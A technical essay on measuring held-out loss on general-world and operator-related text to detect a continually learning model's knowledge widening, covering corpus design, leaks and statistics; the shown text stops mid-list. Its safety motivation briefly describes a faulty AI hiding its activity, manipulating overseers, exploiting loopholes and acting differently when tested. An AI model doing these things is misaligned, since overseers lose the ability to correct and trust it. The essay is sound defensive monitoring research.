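# Held-out loss on out-of-domain text as a cheap indicator that a deployed model's knowledge is widening

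## What is being measured, and why anyone would watch it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its knowledge comes mostly from its training text, so a developer building a specialised system can limit what that text covers. A model for designing proteins, for example, doesn't need to be trained on newspapers or the staff directory of the laboratory that runs it. Some arguments for trusting an AI system rely on it having little knowledge of the wider world, and even less of its operator (the people and organisation that run and oversee it), because it then has less information to act on if something goes wrong.

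An argument that relies on a system's ignorance describes the system at release. If the system keeps learning in use, it may lose that ignorance without anyone intending it. One way to watch for this that takes little effort is to regularly measure how badly the model predicts text it has never trained on, about subjects outside its task. This prediction error is called held-out loss. If it falls, the model has got better at predicting such text, which may be an early sign that its knowledge is widening.

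### The case for a system that knows little

In the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain their concern about any advanced AI system that models human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and its developers first test it on invented cities and review the results. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people tend to approve of, some of the design's appeal may come from that knowledge, and the developers' review is no longer an independent check on the design.

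They also worry about ordinary bugs. Developers may build the system slightly wrong, and a faulty system with a good psychological model of humans would be much better able to hide its activity, manipulate its overseers, or exploit loopholes they had missed. The STEM AI proposal is an extreme version of the same idea. It would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to confirm that it considers nothing else.

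Kumar and Garrabrant do not think their arguments are decisive. They concede that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about the people who set it, and that it is hard to tell a system what you want when it has no idea what people want. Oversight is another difficulty, because people who watch and correct a system's reasoning teach it about themselves. If the system keeps learning after release, it may well learn from those corrections.

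Some experimental evidence now supports keeping models ignorant of dangerous subjects as a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew little about that subject, with no measurable loss on other subjects. They also stayed ignorant through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. So a gap in a model's knowledge can be fairly durable, but the same models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

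### Models that go on learning

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses the running example of an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests for hacking ability and then learns from its users for six months. Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. The assistant ends up knowing more about exploiting software than the version the testers saw, so their report no longer describes the deployed model. A forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, raises the same concern about testing before deployment.

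One remedy in the Oxford piece is a "drift bound". The developer keeps the deployed model within some measurable distance of the version that was tested, and new tests start automatically if the model exceeds that distance. The piece doesn't specify how to measure the distance. Held-out loss is one possible measure, though a crude one.

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still thought continual learning at scale was some way off for the most advanced models, but at least one specialised product already comes close. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. In each cycle, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), Cursor gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It can deploy a new version as often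 as every five hours. The company is also exploring versions for specific organisations.

Cursor's account does not depend on Composer being ignorant of anything, so it illustrates the learning but not the safety argument. Before each release, Cursor tests whether the new version has become significantly worse. A model that had picked up knowledge outside its task would easily pass such tests.

From here on, an update means any change to the deployed system after release, whether to its weights, its adapters (small sets of extra weights added on top of the original ones) or its stored memory. The Oxford piece reasonably sets memory and document retrieval aside, since an operator can delete a stored document but cannot easily delete something from the weights. Stored memory is included here because it is part of what a system knows.

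### Held-out loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score a text, the evaluator runs it through the model, reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the whole text with the sign reversed:

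L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. L is the held-out loss if the text was never in the training data. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and a token it gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 nats. The check takes little effort because the model writes no answers and nobody has to grade any.

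Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

For example, we can score "The manager is Imran", a four-token sentence from a staff notice, with the model as released and again after some months of updates. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability at release | Loss (nats) | Probability after updates | Loss (nats) |
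|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| manager | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Imran | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 1.84 | | 0.87 |

The held-out loss falls from 1.84 to 0.87 nats per token, and perplexity from 6.3 to 2.4. All of the fall comes from the name "Imran", which is a fact-bearing token, one of the few in a text that a reader can predict well only by knowing the fact stated. The other three words are ordinary English, and the model predicted them equally well on the first and last days. Real prose has far more ordinary words per name than this example sentence, so learning the same fact would lower a real document's average loss much less.

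Loss per token isn't directly comparable between two models that split text into tokens differently, because they average over different numbers of tokens. The usual fix is to use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. For example, "The manager is Imran" is 20 bytes long, and its total loss falls from 10.6 bits at release to 5 bits after the updates, or from 0.53 to 0.25 bits per byte. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, consider this a partial fix and prefer to hold the vocabulary constant. An operator who follows one model through its updates can usually do that, and needs bits per byte mainly if an update replaces the underlying model.

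### Why the number never reaches zero

No model can predict text perfectly, because writers have choices. After "The manager is" a sentence might go on with a name, or with "away", or with "right", and knowing everything about the office would not settle which. Information theory splits the expected loss accordingly:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

In this formula, p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even when the true probabilities are known. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. As a model keeps improving, its loss therefore approaches the entropy from above, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*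 (2026) explains.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates the split between entropy and divergence with an old puzzle sentence, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader has no doubt that "they" are the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer to "Who feared violence?" is zero. A model that gives equal probability to councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it divergence. The loss arises because the model lacks the knowledge that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence. Monitoring by loss depends on this link between prediction and knowledge.

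Arora and Goyal point out that the corpus and the model's scores do not reveal how much of the loss on ordinary text is entropy; finding out would require measuring how well people predict the same words. Researchers can estimate this entropy floor by fitting a curve to the losses of increasingly large models and seeing where it levels off. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this for small images but could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language. A later fit, which Arora and Goyal quote, gives a figure for language, but it holds only for one architecture, training method and tokenizer. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers share perplexity as a common measure, but it still lists the unknown floor among perplexity's problems.

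The text's entropy matters less for monitoring because it stays the same each time the text is scored. When the evaluator subtracts the later loss from the earlier one, the entropy cancels, leaving an estimate of how much closer the model's predictions have come to the true probabilities. A single score of 1.84 means very little, but a fall from 1.84 to 0.87 on the same text means that the model has changed in a way that suits that text. It might have learned only a name, a house style or where the line breaks go.

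### Predicting a fact, storing it and using it

One of Magnusson and colleagues' results shows how poorly a model's predictions can reflect its knowledge. A single model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that contained some of the same kind of text. Collections can differ in how their compilers cleaned and formatted them, and a model that has never seen a format can predict it very badly however much it knows about the subject. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model understood only the first collection.

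A model can predict a sentence without having stored the fact it states. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as information that a model has kept from its training data in a form detached from the original wording. A model that has only memorised the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" may fail when the same fact is worded differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) points out that a model able to reproduce a passage exactly may still fail to answer questions about it.

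O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained small open models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and then asked questions that the training had not included. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required applying it, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer twice, strictly for the right conclusion and leniently for whether it contained the fact. When the training had only repeated one statement of the fact, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. The models could often state that Zorvathine melts in the cold and still be wrong about whether the vessel would work. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

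O'Neill and colleagues then wrote twenty facts into a model one after another and retested the early ones. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier. Yet the probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact stayed well above its starting point. In the median case, 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. An evaluator looking only at loss on those sentences would have concluded that the model still had the facts. However, the study tracked only one standard sentence per fact, which is closer to a test of recitation than a score on fresh text would be.

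Usable knowledge is information that a system can use to answer, infer or act, not just to predict the text that states it. A system's breadth is the range of subjects on which it has usable knowledge. The safety argument is about breadth, because a system needs usable knowledge to exploit a loophole, and being able to complete a sentence is not enough. Held-out loss, however, measures how well the system predicts text. Usable knowledge also doesn't have to be in the weights. For example, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use information supplied in the prompt.

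### Two kinds of text and two questions

An operator who wants to watch for widening knowledge needs two kinds of held-out text. A general-world corpus covers many subjects unrelated to the model's task, and an operator-related corpus covers the operator's staff, organisation, systems and procedures. The operator-related corpus is more relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, since a system trying to get round its overseers would gain more from knowing who approves its updates than from knowing the rivers of Europe. The general-world corpus is needed because an operator cannot list in advance everything that might matter.

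Researchers who study continual learning already keep records of this sort. *TFGN* (2026), for example, measures the model's perplexity on held-out text from every domain after each phase of training, and records the results in a table with a row for each phase and a column for each domain. The table is used to catch forgetting, which appears as a rise in perplexity. Someone watching for widening knowledge would keep the same table and treat falls in perplexity as the warning sign.

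How useful such a table is depends on two questions. The first is whether a lower loss on one of these corpora means the model has gained knowledge it can use, or has only learned the style of the text. The second is whether the system's knowledge could have widened even if the loss stayed flat.

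## Choosing the texts and scoring the model

A careless choice of text can change the loss much more than anything the model learns, so neither question is worth asking unless the measurement is careful. The most thorough published guide is Paloma, a benchmark from Magnusson and colleagues that includes a large collection of test texts and rules for scoring models on them. They built it to compare models trained on different data. An operator follows a single model through its updates, so some of their rules matter less here, but the rule about test text leaking into the training data matters much more.

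### Paloma and its five guidelines

Paloma contains about 124 million tokens from 16 sources, which Magnusson and colleagues divided into 546 domains, aiming for at least 100,000 tokens in each. A domain is one kind of text, such as the posts of a single Reddit forum or code in a single programming language. Separate domains help detect widening knowledge, because a model that had learned a lot about one subject might improve sharply on a few domains while its average over all 546 barely changed.

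| Guideline | What it asks for when comparing models | What it means for one model over time |
|---|---|---|
| Decontamination | Remove training documents that share text with the test set | Repeat the check for every update, because user data can contain test text |
| Training order | Give every model its training data in the same order | Users decide the order, so keep a record of what went into each update |
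| Subsampling | Take enough text from each domain for a stable score | Draw the sample once and keep it |
| Vocabulary | Use one tokenizer, or else bits per byte | Nothing to do unless an update replaces the underlying model |
| Evaluation format | Feed documents to every model in the same way | Fix the input length and layout at release |

Loss also depends on input length, which is easy to overlook. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the evaluator has to cut long documents into pieces, and the model has little preceding text to use when it predicts the first words of each piece. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how much the preceding text helps. It expresses loss as a compression rate, which is the size of a text after ideal compression using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. One percentage point equals 0.08 bits per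 byte. On scientific papers, the rate for Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, was 1.7 points lower between the 16th and 32nd kilobytes of a document than in the second kilobyte, a big difference given that its average on such papers is about 7%. An operator who lengthened the input halfway through a year of monitoring would see the loss drop even if the model had learned nothing.

### How formatting can swamp content

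A text's formatting can affect a model's perplexity, and Magnusson and colleagues found an extreme case. They trained a model on C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, and tested it on two collections of academic papers. It did well on peS2o, which holds papers as plain text, with a perplexity of 14. It failed on the arXiv part of RedPajama, with a perplexity of 391,171. Much of the arXiv text is LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians and physicists write in, which is full of curly brackets. The model had seen hardly any, because C4 leaves out every web page with a curly bracket as a quick way to get rid of program code. That probably explains much of the gap.

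A perplexity of 391,171 is worse than giving every token the same probability, which would produce a perplexity of about 50,000 because the model's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The C4 model's perplexity was nearly eight times higher because it gave tiny probabilities to symbols that appeared repeatedly.

The two scores are 2.6 and 12.9 nats per token. Suppose 1% of a general-world corpus is LaTeX of this kind, and an update teaches the model to expect brackets because some users paste in their papers. If its loss on that 1% falls by the full 10 nats, the average over the whole corpus falls by 0.1, even though the model has learned no physics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only about 0.08 on OpenAI's main test text. The simplest precaution is to score every domain separately at release and clean up or drop any domain with an absurd perplexity.

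### Leaks into a fixed corpus

The simplest design is to choose the texts once and always score the model on them. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI does this with its main test text, a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training. A fixed corpus works as long as the developer controls what goes into training.

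A model that learns from its users keeps getting new training data, including news articles, manuals and other people's emails that they paste in. If a test document is among them, the model may memorise it, and the loss on that document will fall for a reason that has little to do with the breadth of the model's knowledge.

To prevent leaks, Magnusson and colleagues compared the training data with the test set paragraph by paragraph and discarded any training document with a match. An operator can run the same filter over the data for each update. If discarding user data is impractical, the operator can drop the matching test document and recalculate the earlier scores without it.

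Tan and colleagues point out that leaks range from exact copies to overlap in meaning, which a search for matching strings will miss. This is a serious weakness for an ordinary benchmark, but it matters much less when the aim is to detect widening knowledge. If a model has read another account of the flood described in a test article, and so predicts that article better, it has learned something about the flood, and the operator wants to know that.

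A leak is hard to spot from the loss alone. Researchers often treat unusually low perplexity as a sign that a model has seen the test text, but this sign can conflict with others. *CodeReviewQA* (2025) compares two models of about 70 billion parameters on an older and a newer set of code reviews. The models had far lower perplexity on the older set, which suggests a leak, but they were also worse at reproducing its five-token sequences exactly, which suggests the opposite.

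### Fresh text and a frozen copy

The alternative is a rolling corpus, which the evaluator keeps replacing with newly written text. Tan and colleagues used one to test 80 models. Their July 2026 edition has 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and several programming languages. They removed near-duplicates and garbled text, and cut each sample to fit within 3,584 tokens under eight tokenizers, so that every model was tested on the same words. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov similarly tested the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and other material newer than any of their training data.

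Both studies scored models that had stopped learning. A model that keeps learning has no cutoff date, and it may train on a new text within days of publication. The operator therefore has to score new text before an update can include it. Even this doesn't guarantee that the text is unseen, because, as Tan and colleagues concede, a model may have seen copies before the official publication. They also concede that the risk of leaks grows as a test set ages.

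Fresh text also varies in difficulty. In Tan and colleagues' results, Gemma-4-31B has a compression rate of 3.2% on C++ code and 9.2% on English fiction. Shifting ten percent of the corpus from C++ to fiction would raise the overall rate by 0.6 points, about the difference between Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model less than a third of its size. Tan and colleagues prevent this by giving each category equal weight, but they can't control what people write about, and one month's news may have more unfamiliar names than another's.

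For this reason, the operator should score each batch of fresh text with both the current model and a frozen copy of the model as first released. Suppose both have a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on January's text. On June's text, which is harder, the frozen copy's loss is 0.64 and the updated model's is 0.62. The updated model is now 0.02 better than the frozen copy, but an operator who looked only at the updated model would see its loss rise by 0.02 and might conclude that it had forgotten something. Some of the improvement over the frozen copy may only reflect that copy's growing age, since the date of a text itself affects loss.

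Keeping both fixed and fresh texts seems sensible. If the loss on the fixed texts falls steadily while the updated model does not improve on fresh ones, a leak is the first thing to suspect. The operator should also store the exact text of every batch. Ivanov published the code for collecting the test data but withheld the data for copyright reasons, and warns that running the code again may not produce identical text.

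### Text about the operator

An operator-related corpus might include staff lists, organisation charts, meeting notes, incident reports and the manuals for the systems that run the model. Given Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, the most useful documents probably cover oversight, including who approves an update, what the monitoring software checks for and how to shut the model down.

Such a corpus will be small. A laboratory that can spare 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each has 300,000 tokens, about as much as three of Paloma's 546 domains. Much of that will be repeated headings and standard wording. Even a large company can run short of suitable text. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI admits its published figures are based on only a small amount of held-out data.

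The corpus is also sensitive. The usual safeguard, replacing the names of people and systems with invented ones, doesn't work here because it would remove most of the tokens that carry facts. The test would then measure how well the model predicts office prose.

The operator also has to keep these documents away from the learning system. Scoring a text does not change the model's weights, but if the system saves everything it reads and later trains on it, the model could learn the test documents. The safest arrangement is to score a separate copy of the system with logging turned off, then delete that copy. The documents must also be out of reach of any search tool the live system uses.

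A planted marker can show whether this separation has failed. The operator adds 30 random digits to each document, excludes them from the main score and measures the loss on them separately. Knowledge of the organisation can't bring the expected loss on random digits below ln 10, or about 2.3 nats per digit. If the loss on the digits drops well below that, the model has almost certainly seen the file. The marker won't catch a leak if someone copies only part of a document, without the digits.

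### Earlier tests of what models know about their makers

Researchers have studied a related kind of knowledge called situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that this applies to itself. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), researchers first tested for this by asking models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) describes later work that also covers behaviour, such as whether a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently as a result.

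None of these tests uses held-out loss, and apparently no one has published an attempt to track a model's knowledge of its operator that way. The closest example is OpenAI's score on its own code. That code is text about the operator's systems, but OpenAI uses the score to judge how well its base models are improving in general.

A result from Microsoft suggests that the score is a poor measure of knowledge about OpenAI in particular. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says the company scored its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If, as seems likely, Microsoft did not train its model on OpenAI's private code, then a model can predict a company's code well just by being good at code. An operator-related corpus should therefore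 contain plenty of text about particular people and procedures, where general skill helps less.

Loss also can't show whether a model relates what it has learned to itself. *Taken out of context* compares a model that doesn't to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He could read all about a film star called Brad Pitt without realising that he was the star. Similarly, a model might learn every name in a laboratory's staff directory and reach a low loss on the laboratory's memos without recognising that this laboratory runs it.

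### Which part of the system to score

Most published loss figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this kind of loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and be helpful. Tan and colleagues also restrict their method to base models. An operator needs to measure the version in use, because the updates may themselves be reinforcement learning, as they are for Cursor's Composer. That version's loss may be higher than the published figures for base models, since further training shifts its predictions towards the style of an assistant, but the operator only needs to compare it with the loss of the same assistant at release.

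The operator then has to decide how much of the deployed system to include:

- **The weights alone.** This is the easiest score to obtain and reproduce, but it leaves out anything the system has learned through adapters or stored memory.
- **The weights with their adapters.** If different customers have different adapters, each combination is in effect a separate model and needs its own score.
- **The whole system, with its memory and any document search.** This is closest to what users actually deal with, and it is the hardest to score fairly.

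In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that, roughly, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply it. In a system with memory, the software also stores knowledge outside the weights, which a score for the weights alone does not measure.

To score the whole system, the evaluator lets it search its memory as it normally would, puts the results in front of the test passage and averages the loss over the passage only. In the earlier example, "The manager is Imran", a search for the whole sentence will find notes about Imran and make the name easy to predict, because the query already included it. A fair search uses only the words before the name. The evaluator must therefore go through each document in short stretches, searching again before each one, which makes the process much slower.

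The difference between the scores with and without memory is an estimate of how much the memory helps on that text. The estimate will be slightly too high, because almost any relevant text placed before a passage makes the passage easier to predict. In all three setups, the model has to predict each token immediately, without reasoning first. OpenAI lists this as one of the measure's limits, because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity.

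### Token probabilities and the cost of a run

All of this requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a text it didn't write. An operator who has the weights can compute these directly. Many commercial interfaces return only the model's answer or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so an operator who rents a model through one of them would have to ask the provider to do the scoring and hand over the operator-related corpus. Having the weights isn't always enough. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine.

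The computation itself is cheap. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 62 million tokens of text, which is half of Paloma, that makes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (62 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 21,700 seconds, or six hours, which would cost $18 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The model is too big for most single GPUs, so in practice several would share the work and finish sooner. A corpus the size of Tan and colleagues', at most 25 million tokens, would take under two and a half GPU-hours. The 300,000 tokens about the operator would take less than two minutes. Scoring fresh text with the frozen copy as well doubles the cost, but the operator needs to score a fixed corpus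 with the frozen copy only once.

Tests in which the model writes out its reasoning take more GPU time, and someone has to grade the answers. Suppose a suite has 5,000 tasks and the model writes 12,000 tokens on each. Writing those 60 million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as scoring 60 million tokens of existing text. But the model has to write tokens one after another, whereas it can score many at the same time, so the hardware sits idle for much of the run. If it works at a tenth of the scoring speed, the suite takes about 60 GPU-hours.

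Multiple-choice tests also take very little computation if they are scored by checking which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely. Tan and colleagues scored all 80 of their models this way on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Such tests measure knowledge more directly than loss does, but an operator who wanted one about its own staff and procedures would have to write the questions and keep them up to date.

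## How small a gain in knowledge the average can show

Learning the name "Imran" more than halved the loss on a four-token sentence, but the same gain almost vanishes in the average over a large corpus. The size of the effect is

change in mean loss = share of tokens affected × average change on each of them

This dilution means that a model can learn a fair number of facts before the average visibly moves.

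### Two hundred tokens in a million

The figures in this example are illustrative. A general-world corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, or a million tokens. After some months of updates, the model has learned facts that help it predict 200 of them. On those fact-bearing tokens its loss falls from 6 nats to 1, which means that the probability of the right token goes from about 0.25% to 37%. That is a huge improvement, but the mean over the whole corpus falls by only

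(200 / 1,000,000) × 5 = 0.001 nats.

Any update also slightly changes the model's loss on ordinary words, raising it in some documents and lowering it in others. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats across documents. Dividing this by the square root of the number of documents gives the standard error, the typical error in the mean due to the choice of documents, which here is about 0.0006 nats. The fall is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If the operator scores only the 200 tokens, the same gain in knowledge is easy to detect.

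| | Whole corpus | The 200 tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Units averaged | 1,000 documents | 200 tokens |
| Mean fall (nats) | 0.001 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.02 | 3 |
| Standard error | 0.0006 | 0.21 |
| Fall in standard errors | 1.6 | 23.6 |

An operator can calculate in advance the smallest fall in average loss that a test on a given corpus can detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the result is 2.8 standard errors. In the example, that is 0.0018 nats, which is equivalent to about 350 tokens improving by 5 nats each. If only 200 tokens improved by that much, the test would detect the change about one time in three.

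Adding text helps only if the new text also contains things the model has learned. If the corpus quadruples to 4,000 documents and none of the new ones do, the fall in average loss shrinks to a quarter while the standard error only halves, so the result drops from 1.6 standard errors to 0.8. For the same reason, a small corpus of operator-related text can still show a gain. With 300 documents of 1,000 tokens and the same spread, just under 200 improved tokens would be enough, and documents full of names and procedures have many tokens that could improve.

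### Common words carry most of the loss

Magnusson and colleagues measured how much each entry in the vocabulary of Pythia-7B, an open model, contributes to its total loss on pages from 100 large websites. Common entries have a low loss each time they occur, but they occur so often that 5% of the vocabulary accounts for roughly half of the total loss. Most surnames and project names are probably built from the other 95%.

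They also compared Pythia-7B with the smaller Pythia-1B. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one was better on between 8.5% and 32.1% of vocabulary entries, depending on the source of the text, and did best among the rare ones. An average can therefore improve while predictions of many rare strings get worse, and most facts about particular people would show up in rare strings.

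### Scoring the same documents before and after

The measured loss depends on which documents are sampled. Magnusson and colleagues scored a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on random samples of C4, a collection of web pages. Across four samples of 4 million tokens, its perplexity was 16.14 ± 0.11. With 40 million tokens it was 16.18 ± 0.03. Those spreads correspond to about 0.007 and 0.002 nats of loss. An operator who drew a new sample of 4 million tokens every month would therefore see the loss move by around 0.007 nats even if the model never changed, which is seven times the fall in the example.

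The remedy is to score both versions of the model on the same documents and take the difference for each document. Statisticians call these paired differences. Miller's formulas show why this works:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are a document's loss before and after the updates. A document full of part numbers is hard for both versions of the model and a nursery rhyme is easy for both, so the covariance is large and cancels most of the variance. Suppose the standard deviation of loss across documents is 0.5 nats. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 documents would give a standard error of 0.022 nats, against 0.0006 for paired differences. Each separate sample would need 1.25 million documents to match that precision.

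Loss also avoids a source of noise in tests where a model writes answers. The model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and pairing can't remove the noise this adds. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4 percentage points, or 1 to 2 if the evaluator also averages over repeated answers. Loss is computed directly from the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need this averaging.

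Joining documents end to end to fill each input can reduce this precision. When Magnusson and colleagues did this, the spread in perplexity was 0.91 with 4 million tokens and 3.25 with 40 million, so more text did not help. They suspect the cause is that joining cuts documents at arbitrary points. The evidence is preliminary, partly because they reshuffled the documents for every sample size when joining them but not when feeding them in separately. Still, feeding in each document separately is an easy precaution.

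### Facts in the same document are not independent

The 23.6 standard errors in the table were calculated as if the 200 tokens were separate pieces of evidence, which they probably aren't. A memo that names a new manager five times provides something closer to one piece of evidence than five, and a model that has learned about one reorganisation will predict several names in the memo announcing it.

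In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled it to 1.34. The correction varies a lot between tests, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

In the example, suppose the 200 tokens come from 20 documents, with ten in each. In the worst case, the losses on the ten tokens in a document are perfectly correlated, so there are only 20 independent observations. The standard error is then 3/√20, or 0.67 nats, and the fall is 7.5 standard errors. That is still very strong evidence, but the same correction would reduce a result of three standard errors to about one. The whole-corpus figure already treats each document as one unit, though it too would overstate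 the precision if fifty of the documents covered the same event.

Instead of using the formula, one can draw whole documents at random, with replacement, thousands of times and see how much the mean varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions in the same way, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Software for paired and clustered comparisons already exists, such as the Python library that *evalci* (2026) describes.

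None of these methods accounts for the randomness of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions of a small model on the same science questions, and its accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A standard error based on the choice of questions would not include that variation. An operator whose system updates often can average the scores of several consecutive versions. A fall in loss that reflects real learning should persist across them, unlike random variation from a single update.

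### Gains in one subject and forgetting in another

A model can also learn a lot while its average loss stays the same. Suppose a corpus has 100 domains of equal size. Updates lower the loss by 0.045 nats in ten chemistry domains, but the model forgets a little of everything else, and the loss in the other 90 rises by 0.005 nats. The average change is zero, although the model knows much more chemistry than it did at release.

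Offsetting changes like these are common. Magnusson and colleagues compared their models after about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training. Between those points, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains, and one trained on a similar web collection got worse on 43. An average combines losses and gains, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separately counts the questions a model stopped answering correctly after further training and those it started answering correctly. Further training on text from one domain caused moderate forgetting and low to moderate gains on questions the model had previously got wrong.

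The operator should therefore report every domain separately, which also helps with dilution when the new facts are concentrated in one domain. Suppose the million-token corpus is divided into ten domains of 100 documents each. If all 200 fact-bearing tokens are in one domain, its mean loss falls by 0.01 nats with a standard error of 0.002. The drop is five standard errors, although the same change was too small to detect in the whole corpus. But if the 200 tokens are spread evenly, the loss in each domain falls by only 0.001 nats with the same standard error, so the change is even harder to detect than in the whole corpus.

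Testing more domains also produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, testing Paloma's 546 domains would give about 27 significant results on average even if nothing had changed, and roughly half of them would be falls in loss. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.8 for ten domains and 3.9 for 546. The concentrated gain in the example passes both thresholds, but many smaller gains would not. Grouping the domains into ten or twenty subjects before seeing any results seems a reasonable compromise, especially as testing every month multiplies the false alarms again.

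### Choosing the tokens that matter

Averaging has caused the same trouble in research on long documents. Developers often used perplexity to show that a model could handle long inputs, but models with low perplexity did not reliably do well on tasks that required reading those inputs. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to averaging over all tokens. In one of the paper's tests, a model has to find a number in a long list and report it in a set sentence. Only the number depends on the list, so a model could predict the rest of the sentence without it. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the other words hardly did.

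Ordinary prose doesn't come with the answers marked, so Fang and colleagues developed a way to find the key tokens automatically. A strong model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if it meets two conditions:

- The full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it at least 7.4 times as likely.
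- Its log-probability with the full text is above −2, or a probability of about 13.5%. This leaves out tokens that are hard to predict whatever the model has read.

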